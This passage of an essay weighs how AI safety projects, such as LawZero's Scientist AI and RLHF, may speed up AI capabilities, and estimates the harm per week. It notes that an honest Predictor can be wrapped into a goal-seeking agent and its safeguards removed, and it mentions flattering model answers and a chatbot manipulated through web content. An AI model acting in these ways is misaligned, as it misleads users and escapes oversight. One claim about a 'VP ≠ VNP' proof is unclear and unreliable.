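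Even if the risk from each answer is limited, the total risk grows with the number of answers. If each of 100 actions has an independent 0.5% risk of harm, like action B, the chance that at least one causes harm is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest dividing an overall risk budget among the answers, but leave the details to future work.

They also try to show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Their main theorem is

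chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

If randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

The argument that R is tiny depends on how many separate mistakes a disaster would require. The paper's example is a Predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 important replies to each of them. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

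But the mistakes might have a common cause. A Predictor that underestimated the harm of flattery could misjudge most of the 10,000 replies in the same way. The paper presents the figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not require the mistakes to be independent, but if they are not, R could be much larger. Bengio and colleagues accept that nobody can calculate R or C directly in practice. Researchers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors, but failing to find any would not be enough to confirm it.

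### Turning the Predictor into an agent

Even a perfectly honest Predictor could serve somebody else's goals. Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees do not prevent people from using the Predictor inside an agent, and they exclude deliberate misuse and the safety of such agents from their argument. Similarly, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues argue in *The Scientist AI* that a language model that only predicts text has no goals of its own, but that developers can easily give it some through further training or surrounding software.

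For the Predictor, a short program would be enough:

1. Ask a language model to suggest ten actions.
2. Ask the Predictor how likely each is to achieve the goal.
3. Carry out the most promising one, observe the result and start again.

The Predictor would still have no goals and would answer every question truthfully. The goal would be in the program, just as the choice of action A came from a planner that ignored the risk.

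Fornasiere and colleagues think somebody will have to restrict access to the system. They hope a public version could be safe if it answered only factual questions and refused to predict what agents would do, such as how an expert chemist would make a drug. That rule would not stop the program above, which asks only about the results of actions, so the harm check would have to stop it. Anyone with their own copy of the trained Predictor could remove both protections.

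LawZero also plans to build agents, and its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as part of its current research. LawZero wants to keep any goals in separate code that people can inspect, and to use the Predictor as a guardrail that blocks dangerous actions. Such an agent would probably be safer than one that had picked up hidden goals in training. But the work would also show other developers how to turn the Predictor into an agent, and they might copy the design without the guardrail.

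Some of the speed-up is intentional. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 proposal lists three uses for a Scientist AI, which are helping scientists, guarding against unsafe agents, and helping researchers build even smarter AI more safely. An assessor should count the third as a capability gain, even though its purpose is safety. LawZero also says its approach involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. If so, the method would attract even developers who care nothing about safety, as with process supervision.

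### How far the work has got

By late 2026 LawZero had published a detailed theory but had not released a working Scientist AI, so outsiders could copy little besides its ideas. In November, LawZero's *Research* listed papers but no system. One of the papers describes an experiment in which existing language models could detect when researchers had tampered with their internal activity. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AI. LawZero says it is testing the components at increasing scale, so it probably has prototypes. But the 2026 safety paper lists only the requirements for separating facts from claims, not an algorithm for doing so.

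LawZero began with $40 million from philanthropists, and LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million. Patriquin (2026) reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that it had about 40 staff in July and planned to have 100 within a year. Its immediate aim is to build a guardrail, but its final product is undecided, and vice-president Catherine Saine told Patriquin that LawZero might eventually offer a completely new alternative to ChatGPT or Claude. The choice matters a great deal for spillovers, because a guardrail mainly has to recognise harm well, while a rival to Claude would have to match the best commercial models at everything their customers use them for.

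Commercial world models were already ahead in planning before LawZero had any results to show. Meta released V-JEPA 2 in June 2025, after training it on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. To move an object, a robot used the model to predict the results of many possible movements and chose the movement whose predicted result was closest to a picture of the goal. This is the planner from the example with actions A, B and C, without the gatekeeper. Two months later Google DeepMind announced Genie 3, which turns a written description into a scene that a person or an AI agent can explore for several minutes. The company used it to test an agent.

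These models would make poor gatekeepers because they predict what a camera would see and do not estimate the probability that a plan will injure someone or break the law. General language models compete more closely with the Predictor, since a developer can already ask one how likely a plan is to work, though its answer may be overconfident or flattering. LawZero may have better ideas for making such answers honest, but it has not yet shown that they work in a large system.

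LawZero is therefore unlikely to have sped up AI much so far. That could change quickly if the Predictor answers ordinary questions better than language models trained with similar computing power. Developers would then want to copy it, even if no one had shown that it was honest about harm.

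## Estimating how much sooner AI would advance

If developers copied something like LawZero's Predictor, the harm would depend partly on how long they would otherwise have waited for an equivalent. An assessor can estimate the speed-up from any output in three steps:

1. Size the gain, which is how much more capable or how much cheaper AI becomes once developers use the output.
2. Ask when others would have made the same gain.
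3. Convert the difference into days or weeks of progress.

The estimate will be rough, but it should at least distinguish a project that might bring powerful AI forward by hours from one that might do so by months.

### Turning a gain into weeks

Researchers usually measure progress in algorithms by how much less computing power developers need to reach the same capability. If algorithms become r times as efficient each year, then after t years they are r^t times as efficient. A one-off gain g is worth the time that ordinary progress would take to match it, which in years is

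t = ln(1 + g) / ln r.

Suppose a safety team discovers how to train models 10% more efficiently, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. The discovery is equivalent to about 4.5 weeks of algorithmic progress (ln 1.1 / ln 3 = 0.087 years).

The threefold rate comes mainly from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a study of 231 models. It found that the computing power needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two other estimates, of about threefold and fourfold a year.

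Newer estimates are mostly higher and vary more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put the rate at about 6 times a year. In February 2026 Anson Ho, writing in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, guessed 10 times, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He called the evidence "pretty shoddy". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, while *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60.

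The figure of 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It measures how quickly developers need less compute to reach an existing level of capability. Catching up can be easier than reaching a level first, because developers can train a small model on a better model's answers. An assessor estimating when AI will reach a new level should therefore give this figure less weight.

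Across this wide range, a 10% gain could bring the next level of capability forward by as much as seven weeks or as little as just over one. But the computing power used to train leading language models also grows fivefold each year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, the combined growth is 15-fold, and a 10% gain brings the next level of capability forward by only ln 1.1 / ln 15 years, or 1.8 weeks.

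| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Value of a 10% gain if computing power stays fixed | Value if computing power grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7.2 weeks | 2.2 weeks |
| 3 times | 4.5 weeks | 1.8 weeks |
| 6 times | 2.8 weeks | 1.5 weeks |
| 10 times | 2.2 weeks | 1.3 weeks |
| 60 times | 1.2 weeks | 0.9 weeks |

The right-hand column fits the leading companies better, and its figures are much closer together. As long as computing power keeps growing, competing estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress give answers that differ by little more than a factor of two.

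The size of the gain is often harder to estimate, because a technique may help large models much more or much less than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared modern transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network. At 10^15 arithmetic operations of training, all the improvements it tested together gave a gain of about a factor of eight. Extending the same trend to 10^23 operations gives a factor of more than 20,000, though Ho points out that this is far beyond the sizes the researchers tested. Other techniques work well on small models but less well on large ones. A safety team that measures a 10% gain should repeat the measurement at several model sizes before anyone uses it to estimate how many weeks sooner AI would advance.

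Some gains do not reduce the cost of training, so they need another measure. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index, whose top score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, a project that added one point to the top score would advance AI by about 3.7 weeks. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by two points in September 2026. Models without reasoning improved by only six points a year, so one point would have equaled almost nine weeks of their progress.

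For a project that attracts investment, the assessor can estimate the speedup from how fast spending is already growing. Epoch AI reports that training costs rise 3.5-fold each year. If progress depended only on spending, a lasting 1% increase in spending would bring progress forward by ln 1.01 / ln 3.5 years, or about three days.

### When others would have made the same gain

Now suppose that other researchers would have found the 10% improvement six months after the safety team. From that point on, developers have what they would have had anyway, and the lead disappears. The project matters only if AI reaches a dangerous level in the meantime. With the original lead of 4.5 weeks, three cases are possible:

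| Dangerous level reached with the project | Reached without it | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Week 10 | Week 14.5 | 4.5 weeks |
| Week 24 | Week 26 | 2 weeks |
| Week 40 | Week 40 | None |

In the middle case, the other researchers' discovery in week 26 takes AI straight past the dangerous level. If developers are equally likely to reach that level in any week of the next ten years, the average speed-up is about a day and a half.

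A temporary lead can also have a lasting effect. Cheaper training lets developers run more experiments, which might make their research 2% faster. Over 26 weeks they would gain about half a week of progress, and they would keep it after others found the original improvement. That is more than the average gain of a day and a half from the improvement itself, so an assessor who counts only the original gain could miss most of the harm.

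How long others would need to catch up depends heavily on how long the work takes. Somebody can try a new training trick within days of thinking of it, but mapping the human brain takes far longer. Evidence that others would make the same advance includes competitors' papers, their funding and earlier cases in which two groups found similar things at about the same time. The assessor needs an estimated date, or preferably a range of dates, rather than a forecast like ARIA's that others will get there soon.

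### The dispute over RLHF and ChatGPT

The best-documented attempt to estimate this concerns RLHF, a training method that helped make ChatGPT a success. After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, some people blamed safety researchers for having developed the method. Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 and later led the team, replied in January 2023.

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, explained that he had wanted to reach harder methods of supervising AI. In one of these, debate, two AI systems argue and a person judges between them. Such methods also train a model on people's judgements, so researchers had to get the simple version working first. He thought they would learn more about its failures by building it than by speculating. As for the harm, he argued that

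- RLHF was not yet important to companies' income, because imitation learning (training a model on examples of good answers) worked nearly as well;
- other people would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially;
- safety researchers are a small fraction of the people advancing AI, and they are not trying to advance it quickly;
- avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang, in which people underestimated what models could do and progress later came more abruptly.

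Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, a model OpenAI had released in 2020. He estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, partly because it started a race between Google and Microsoft, and he attributed most of this effect to RLHF. He doubted that others would soon have done the same. Anthropic was the only other laboratory focused on capabilities that had built its own RLHF system, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

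Christiano gave other reasons for ChatGPT's success. It ran on a better model than GPT-3, OpenAI had trained it for conversation, and anybody could use it easily. The public had also failed to notice how much models had improved. He expected that supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect to RLHF. Habryka replied that RLHF made it much easier to stop a chatbot from saying offensive things, which had been the biggest problem with earlier ones. Another commenter suggested that both could be right, because RLHF might improve good answers only modestly but prevent many more bad ones, which matter a lot to a company deciding whether to release a chatbot.

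Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the money than they had thought. Habryka defined AI investment broadly, including spending inside companies such as Google, and estimated the 2023 total at $200 billion to $500 billion. Ten billion dollars would be an increase of 2 to 5%. Christiano had called the figure unreasonable, but was probably happy to accept it under this definition. He guessed that such an increase would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. The spending formula gives a similar estimate of about 0.8 to 2 weeks for a lasting increase.

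Their final estimates were still several times apart:

| Question | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment due to ChatGPT | Probably accepts $10 billion, on a broad definition | About $10 billion |
| Speed-up from releasing ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Contribution of RLHF | A few days, from his own work on RLHF and early language models | At least half of ChatGPT's impact |

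The estimates of 1 to 4 weeks and 8 to 16 weeks are both for the decision to release ChatGPT, not for RLHF research. Christiano's figure of a few days comes from a footnote he added later, in which he guessed that his work from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent. Over four years, 0.3% is about four days. Habryka did not give a separate number of weeks for RLHF. Half of his 8 to 16 weeks for the release would be four to eight weeks, but that would apply to RLHF only if nobody else would have supplied it or a good substitute in time.

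The estimates for the release differ mostly because Habryka expected much of the new money to go directly towards AGI. He guessed that this made it three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment. Multiplying Christiano's estimate of one or two weeks by that factor gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka also expected the money to attract further investment, and saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. Christiano tended to think that technology depends more on fundamentals, such as how good the underlying models are, than on particular events.

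Whether RLHF was necessary affects a different number, the share of ChatGPT's impact that safety researchers are responsible for. Someone could accept Habryka's estimate of 16 weeks and still think RLHF contributed little to the speedup.

Replaceability also reduces the benefit. One commenter argued that Christiano's work had achieved nothing if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and had sped up AI if they would not have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters in itself. That is right, but if his team made RLHF available a year early, companies gained a year to build on it as well as safety researchers. He admitted that safety researchers had not used the time as well as he had hoped. Most of the harder methods had worked poorly on models of GPT-3's generation, and they needed models about 100 times larger than he had expected.

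### Whether small gains compound

In February 2023, the AI safety company Conjecture replied to Christiano in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. It objected that research markets are inefficient, that early gains have large later effects, and that many researchers who each excuse a small gain will together cause a large one.

On the first point, Conjecture argued that few people worked at the leading edge of machine learning and they felt little commercial pressure before ChatGPT. An idea that seems obvious to one researcher may therefore go unused for years. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A small circle of people around the game *AI Dungeon* knew of the technique a few years before it became widely known. Companies then began training models to do it, which made the models considerably more capable.

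This is good evidence that others can take years to make the same advance. But Conjecture also says that markets become more efficient under heavy competition, and competition is far heavier now than in 2022. Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP on the same day, so an assessor should not expect either company to overlook an easy improvement for long. The objection still applies in fields that few companies follow, such as the slow chemistry of synapses.

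Conjecture's argument about compounding relies on a graph of exponential progress, in which a small early increase becomes a large difference later. But the gap in capability can grow without any growth in the time needed to close it. Suppose capability triples each year on some scale, and a project raises it from 100 to 110. Four years later it will be 8,910 instead of 8,100. The gap has grown from 10 points to 810, but developers without the project would need 4.5 weeks to close it, the same as at the start.

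The lead also stays constant if AI speeds up its own development, provided that the pace depends only on how advanced AI already is. AI then passes through the same stages as it would have without the project, a fixed number of weeks earlier. For the lead to grow, the early gain has to change something else, such as how many companies compete or how much they spend. The lead may shrink if later progress has to wait for chip factories that don't open any sooner. An assessor who claims that a gain will compound should therefore be able to explain how it would make later progress faster.

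Estimating each team's effect separately can miss the effect they have together. Suppose ten safety teams would each find the same result in 2027, while companies would not find it until 2029. Each team can truthfully say that its own work doesn't change the date, because the other nine would find the result anyway. But together they bring it forward by two years. A single team may be right to ignore this if the others will continue regardless. A funder who supports several of the teams, or who sets a policy that others will follow, should estimate their combined effect.

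The total still has to be plausible. Christiano had similarly told Habryka that if ChatGPT, GPT-3, Google's decisions and the existence of OpenAI each get credit for a huge part of AI investment, the parts may add up to far more variation than there is to explain. He later corrected the arithmetic in Habryka's favour. For independent causes, the variances add up, and variance is the square of the standard deviation. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, there is room for 100 independent causes of $10 billion each, because 100 × 10² = 100². A claim of $10 billion for ChatGPT therefore passes the test easily. The test is more useful for checking a long list of safety projects that are each said to have saved developers several months.

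Conjecture also rejected the argument about overhangs, saying that there is no clear line between drawing out a capability that a model already has and discovering a new one. Either way, developers learn about the capability sooner. One commenter responded that a delay is unlikely to last if it depends only on nobody thinking of RLHF, since somebody can implement the idea quickly once models are good enough. If so, early work on RLHF caused a shorter speed-up, and postponing that work would have delayed AI only slightly.

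### Evidence since 2023

Later evidence gives some support to Christiano's view that other methods could have replaced RLHF. John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, said in a 2024 interview with Patel, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, that one round of training on human-written examples would not have been enough to make ChatGPT. He said several rounds in which people edited the model's own answers could have got "pretty close", though the work would not have been trivial. Google had also built chatbots before ChatGPT, but designed them more for entertainment than for useful work.

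Microsoft's Bing chatbot is evidence for the opposite view. It behaved so erratically in February 2023 that Habryka considered it commercially unviable. He believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, though he was guessing from outside the company. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. Users could also manipulate Bing through the web pages it searched, which makes the comparison with ChatGPT less fair.

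The timing of GPT-4 helps put an upper bound on how much the release of ChatGPT sped up AI. Schulman said GPT-4 had finished its main training in August 2022, and OpenAI released it in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. Christiano had suggested that GPT-4 would probably have made people take notice if ChatGPT had not. In that case, ChatGPT brought the rush of investment forward by about 15 weeks, and probably brought AGI forward by less, since investment is only one of the things progress depends on. The top of Habryka's range would then be right only if ChatGPT started something that GPT-4 would not have, such as a more intense race. This comparison can't put a bound on the effect of RLHF research, because OpenAI also used RLHF to train GPT-4.

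According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. By the end of 2023, sales were roughly 50 weeks ahead of where they would have been at the later rate. If ChatGPT's early release caused a tenth of this lead, it brought chip sales forward by about five weeks. But GPT-4 and Nvidia's new H100 chip also contributed, and nobody knows how much of the lead each caused.

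RLHF may also have had a longer-term effect, because it gave companies early experience of reinforcement learning on language models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that Epoch's capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast around April 2024, roughly when companies started to rely more on reinforcement learning and reasoning models. The timing alone doesn't show that RLHF contributed to the speedup, and companies had strong reasons to try reinforcement learning on reasoning anyway.

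Overall, this evidence favours Christiano's view of how replaceable RLHF was. The effect of the release remains much less certain, and a reasonable estimate today could range from one week to a little over ten weeks.

### Errors to check for

Several mistakes can change an estimate by more than the choice of growth rate does:

- Counting one advance twice. A method that makes training 10% more efficient also makes it about 9% cheaper, but these are the same gain. Similarly, a paper and the software that implements it may give developers only one advance between them. If an assessor counts extra investment as well, it should be money that the project attracted, and not the savings again.
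- Ignoring extra competitors. The formula for efficiency assumes that the same companies carry on as before. Christiano suggested that more people entering the field might matter more than the weeks themselves, and Habryka worried that a race between Microsoft and Google would make AI harder to regulate. One commenter thought large companies might instead welcome rules that their smaller rivals could not afford. If a new competitor makes the whole field 2% faster, it brings AI forward by about a week for every year it stays in the race.
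- Treating replaceability as all or nothing. Suppose a gain is worth 4.5 weeks and AI will reach a dangerous level in three years. The assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that others would find the gain within six months, a 30% chance that they would take up to two years, and a 20% chance that they would not find it in time. Only the last case preserves the full lead, so the expected speed-up is 0.2 × 4.5 = 0.9 weeks, plus whatever lasting progress developers make while they are ahead. Calling the gain "replaceable" would have reduced this to zero, and calling it "original" would have made it five times too large.

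## Subtracting the harm from a project's expected value

A four-week speed-up in AI capabilities may be acceptable for one project but not for another. To compare the harm with the benefit, an assessor has to express both in the same unit. A convenient one is the basis point, which here means a change of 1 in 10,000 in the probability of an AI catastrophe.

A project's net value is the chance of each outcome times its safety benefit, minus the chance of a spillover times the speed-up in weeks times the harm per week. In symbols,

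V = (p₁b₁ + p₂b₂ + ...) − q × w × h.

Here p₁ is the chance of the first outcome and b₁ is how many basis points it cuts from the risk, and so on for the other outcomes. The chance of a spillover is q, the speed-up is w weeks, and each week adds h basis points to the risk. The estimate of w should already account for replaceability, so the assessor should not discount for it again.

### A worked case

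Suppose a moonshot has a 2% chance of full success, which would cut the risk of catastrophe by 100 basis points. It also has a 38% chance of partial success, which would cut the risk by 1 basis point, and a 60% chance of producing nothing usable. Its gross value is 0.02 × 100 + 0.38 × 1 = 2.38 basis points.

Both kinds of success depend on an advance that AI developers could use, so the chance of a spillover is 40%. If each week of speed-up does 0.5 basis points of harm, the expected harm is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 basis points per week of speed-up.

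| Speed-up | Gross value | Expected harm | Net value | Net value if full success has only a 0.5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.38 | 0 | 2.38 | 0.88 |
| 4 weeks | 2.38 | 0.80 | 1.58 | 0.11 |
| 8 weeks | 2.38 | 1.60 | 0.78 | −0.66 |
| 16 weeks | 2.38 | 3.20 | −0.82 | −2.20 |

The project breaks even at a speed-up of 11.9 weeks (2.38 / 0.2). If the chance of full success is only 0.5%, the gross value falls to 0.88 and the project breaks even at about 4.6 weeks.

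With an eight-week speed-up, the project's expected value is positive only because of the small chance of full success. That outcome would leave the world 96 basis points safer, after subtracting 4 for the speed-up. Partial success, which is 19 times as likely, would leave the world 3 basis points less safe. Benson-Tilsen expects brain emulation research to follow this pattern, doing harm until it is almost complete.

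The assessor should use the average speed-up, which may be much longer than the most likely one. Suppose the advance has an 80% chance of bringing AI forward by two weeks and a 20% chance of bringing it forward by 30 weeks. The average is 7.6 weeks, which gives a net value of 0.86. An assessor who used the most likely figure of two weeks would get 1.98.

### Why long shots are the most sensitive

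In the worked case, the 2% chance of full success supplies 2 of the 2.38 basis points of gross value, while the harm occurs in 40% of cases. An error in estimating the chance of full success therefore changes the expected benefit much more than the expected harm. Lowering that chance from 2% to 0.5% removes 63% of the gross value but only about 4% of the expected harm.

Overestimating the chance of success matters much less for a less ambitious project. Suppose the project has a 68% chance of cutting the risk by 3.5 basis points, which also gives a gross value of 2.38. If the assessor has overestimated its chance of success by the same 1.5 percentage points, its gross value is still 2.33.

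Experience will rarely show whether a moonshot's chance of success was 2% or 0.5%. If a funder backed 50 such projects, the probability that all of them would fail is 36% at a 2% chance of success and 78% at 0.5%. Fifty failures would therefore be only about twice as likely at the lower figure, and nobody has funded 50 comparable moonshots.

It can help to ask how likely full success must be. With a speed-up of eight weeks, the invented project needs at least a 1.2% chance of full success. People who know the field may find it easier to judge whether the chance is above or below that figure than to estimate it from scratch.

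### How much harm a week does

The harm per week is the least certain number in the formula. It is the extra risk from having one less week to prepare, minus any benefit from having powerful AI a week sooner. Nobody has measured either part, but several people have published judgements that an assessor can convert into basis points.

In the earlier example of a deadline for safety work, losing a week has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of making AGI arrive before the work is finished. If missing the deadline always led to catastrophe, the extra risk would be 10 basis points. An assessor who gives this simple picture a 5% chance of being right, and expects no harm otherwise, gets the 0.5 basis points used in the worked case.

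Some researchers' estimates imply much more. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) compares plans that depend on different amounts of political support. The most demanding plan needs strong international cooperation and provides ten years for safety work. Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under that plan, and at 75% if developers make almost no effort. Spread over ten years, the difference of 68 percentage points comes to 13 basis points a week. That is surely too high for an ordinary week, because the two cases also differ in how hard people try and how well they cooperate. If time explained a tenth of the difference, each extra week would reduce the risk by 1.3 basis points.

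Benson-Tilsen has said he would refuse to shorten a 30-year pause in AI development by two years in exchange for an extra 0.1 percentage points' chance of solving alignment within ten years. That is 104 weeks for 10 basis points, so he must value a week of the pause at more than about 0.1 basis points. He made up the numbers to show how he thinks, and they suit a world with plenty of time left. He believes AGI is more likely than not to be over 20 years away, and Byrnes disagrees.

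### Why earlier AI might do little harm, or none

These figures leave out any good that AI might do in the extra week. One writer's estimate of the dollar value of a delay shows how much this can matter. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimated that an extra $300 million would save about 30,000 lives, or roughly $0.50 per day of life. If AGI has a 10% chance of killing ten billion people, delaying it by a day adds an expected billion days of life, worth about $500 million at that rate.

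The same method can give the opposite answer. If AGI has a 90% chance of preventing the 170,000 deaths that occur each day, and each person saved lives another 20,000 days (about 55 years), then delaying it by a day loses about three billion days of life. Neither calculation includes the possibility that more preparation could make the disaster less likely, which is the main reason for wanting a delay.

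Bostrom does include it. His paper on timing compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an illness that would otherwise be fatal. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that they would have 1,400 if superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice were between launching it now and never launching it, a launch would lengthen the average life whenever

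(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. That is true of any risk below 97%.

The more realistic question is when to launch. In Bostrom's next model, safety work lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year while people go on dying of other causes. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which the risk is falling. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, r is about 0.105 and the formula gives about 19%. People facing a 20% risk should then wait eight months, and people facing a 10% risk should not wait at all.

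A funder assessing a spillover needs the value of a single week. About 170,000 people die each day, or 1.2 million a week, which is roughly 1.5 basis points of the world's population. Counting only people now alive, that is the same expected loss as a 1.5 basis point chance that everyone dies. If superintelligence prevented nearly all deaths, getting it a week earlier would save 1.5 basis points and add the 0.5 basis points of harm from the worked case, so the net harm per week would be −1 basis point. A spillover would then be a reason to fund the project, and with a speed-up of eight weeks the project's value would rise from 0.78 to about 5.6.

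This result counts only people who are already alive. If a catastrophe would also destroy a future worth a hundred times as much as their lives, the weekly deaths amount to only about 0.015 basis points of the value at stake, and the speed-up is harmful again. In a comment on the paper, Bostrom said he would not endorse the narrower view all things considered. He had planned a second analysis aimed at minimising existential risk, but set it aside to keep the paper from growing even longer, and warned that it might never get done. In 2003 he had argued that very long delays can be worthwhile for the sake of future generations.

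His simple models also overstate the harm of a short delay. They assume that about one person in 40 dies each year, which gives the right average lifespan but is more than three times the present death rate. The calculation for a single week avoids this problem because it uses actual deaths.

#### Other dangers that AI could reduce

Even someone who cares mostly about future generations might want AI sooner if it would reduce other dangers. Researchers distinguish transition risks, which people face once, from state risks, which build up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition. Launching superintelligence is a transition risk, while living with nuclear weapons and engineered diseases is a state risk that a capable, well-behaved AI might reduce.

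*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the risk of launching AGI too early with the risk of another catastrophe during the wait. In the model, people should keep waiting as long as the percentage by which the chance of a safe launch grows each year exceeds the yearly chance of another catastrophe. Binder was surprised at how easily an AI risk of a few percent could become a rational gamble. If other catastrophes have a 0.1% chance of happening each year and superintelligence would prevent them all, a week's delay adds about 0.19 basis points of risk. Subtracting this would lower the harm per week of speedup from 0.5 to 0.31 basis points.

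Bostrom also cites an economic model in which people can already build doomsday technologies but are not yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing disaster. Faster growth shortens this dangerous period and may improve the odds of long-term survival even if it raises the risk for a while. A later version of the argument assumes that governments regulate technology as well as possible, which a funder worried about spillovers probably doubts.

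Another reason not to wait is that conditions could get worse. In an online exchange about AI policy, one participant was willing to delay AI by at most a year for each 0.1 percentage points of existential risk the delay removed. This figure allowed for a chance of around 1% a year that some shock would leave AI under less careful control. Without such shocks, the same person would wait a year to remove 0.002 percentage points. Another participant guessed that most societies would wait a year to remove about 0.01. These figures imply that getting AI a week earlier is worth between 0.004 and 0.19 basis points of existential risk, far below the 1.5 that comes from counting only people now alive.

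#### Overhangs

Bostrom warns that if AI development paused while chips and algorithms kept improving, progress could be explosive when it resumed. People would also have less experience living with weaker systems. In an extreme case, dangerous AI might by then run on ordinary consumer hardware, where nobody could control it.

A spillover in algorithms has the opposite effect. If computing power grows fivefold a year and a safety project brings AGI forward by four weeks, AGI arrives when the largest training runs are about 12% smaller than they would have been. Developers would then have a little less spare computing power to push it further, but a 12% difference probably wouldn't make the change much less abrupt.

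Most of Bostrom's other objections to slowing AI down concern pauses that governments enforce. He worries about work moving to military programmes or less careful countries, about cheating on treaties, and about a temporary ban becoming permanent. A funder who turns down a grant creates none of these risks, so these objections are no reason to think that spillovers are harmless.

#### Which week the world loses

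Christiano argued that bringing AI forward by a week did not do major harm in 2018, partly because people did so little each week to reduce the risk. If every later stage of AI arrives a week early but lasts as long as it would have, the lost week comes from that early period. The argument is weaker now because many more people work on safety. It also fails for anything that takes a fixed number of years, such as mapping a human brain or negotiating a treaty.

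Bostrom expects time for safety research to be most valuable just after developers build AGI but before they deploy it widely. Researchers could then test the real system and use it to help with their research. He imagines a few weeks or months of very rapid progress on safety, then about a year of fast progress, then slower progress as the easier problems run out. In several of his scenarios, the best plan is to speed up development and then pause once AGI exists. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* similarly favours accepting some earlier risk of losing control to leave more time for making a handover to AI systems safe.

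If they are right, a week lost now does less harm than a week lost at the end. But a spillover can also shorten the final stage. Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions. Such a pause usually ends when a competitor catches up, so a published result that helps the competitor more than the leader leaves less time for those precautions, even if AGI arrives on the same day. The assessor should count this as lost time and weight it more heavily than an ordinary week.

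The harm also depends on who uses the result. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more companies share the same total resources, they spend a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. A spillover that draws new companies into the race may therefore do more harm per week than one that lowers costs for existing companies.

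Different assumptions about the harm per week give very different limits for the worked case:

| Assumption | Risk from losing a week | Benefit of AI a week sooner | Break-even speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen's refused trade, as a minimum | 0.1 | 0 | At most 60 weeks |
| Superintelligence would prevent other catastrophes | 0.5 | 0.19 | About 19 weeks |
| Original worked case | 0.5 | 0 | 11.9 weeks |
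| Time explains a tenth of Greenblatt's range | 1.3 | 0 | 4.6 weeks |
| Only people now alive count | 0.5 | 1.5 | None, since a speed-up adds value |

### Whether to subtract the harm at all

The best argument for subtracting the harm is consistency. Supporters of a moonshot often say that even a failed attempt will leave behind useful tools, ideas and trained people. In the worked case, partial success is worth 1 basis point because of these byproducts. Anyone who counts them must also count the harmful byproducts of the same failure, which subtract 2 basis points if the speed-up is four weeks. Ignoring both would also be consistent, but it would value the project at 1.96 basis points instead of 1.58.

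If the funder does not subtract the harm, probably nobody will. Nielsen points out that markets improve safety quickly when a danger directly harms customers. Three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jets, crashed within a year of entering service, and other manufacturers soon learned to build much safer aircraft. Markets do much worse when harm is slow, hard to measure or spread over many people, and the harm from a spillover is usually all three. The AI developer gets a better product and the safety team builds a reputation, while everyone else bears the risk.

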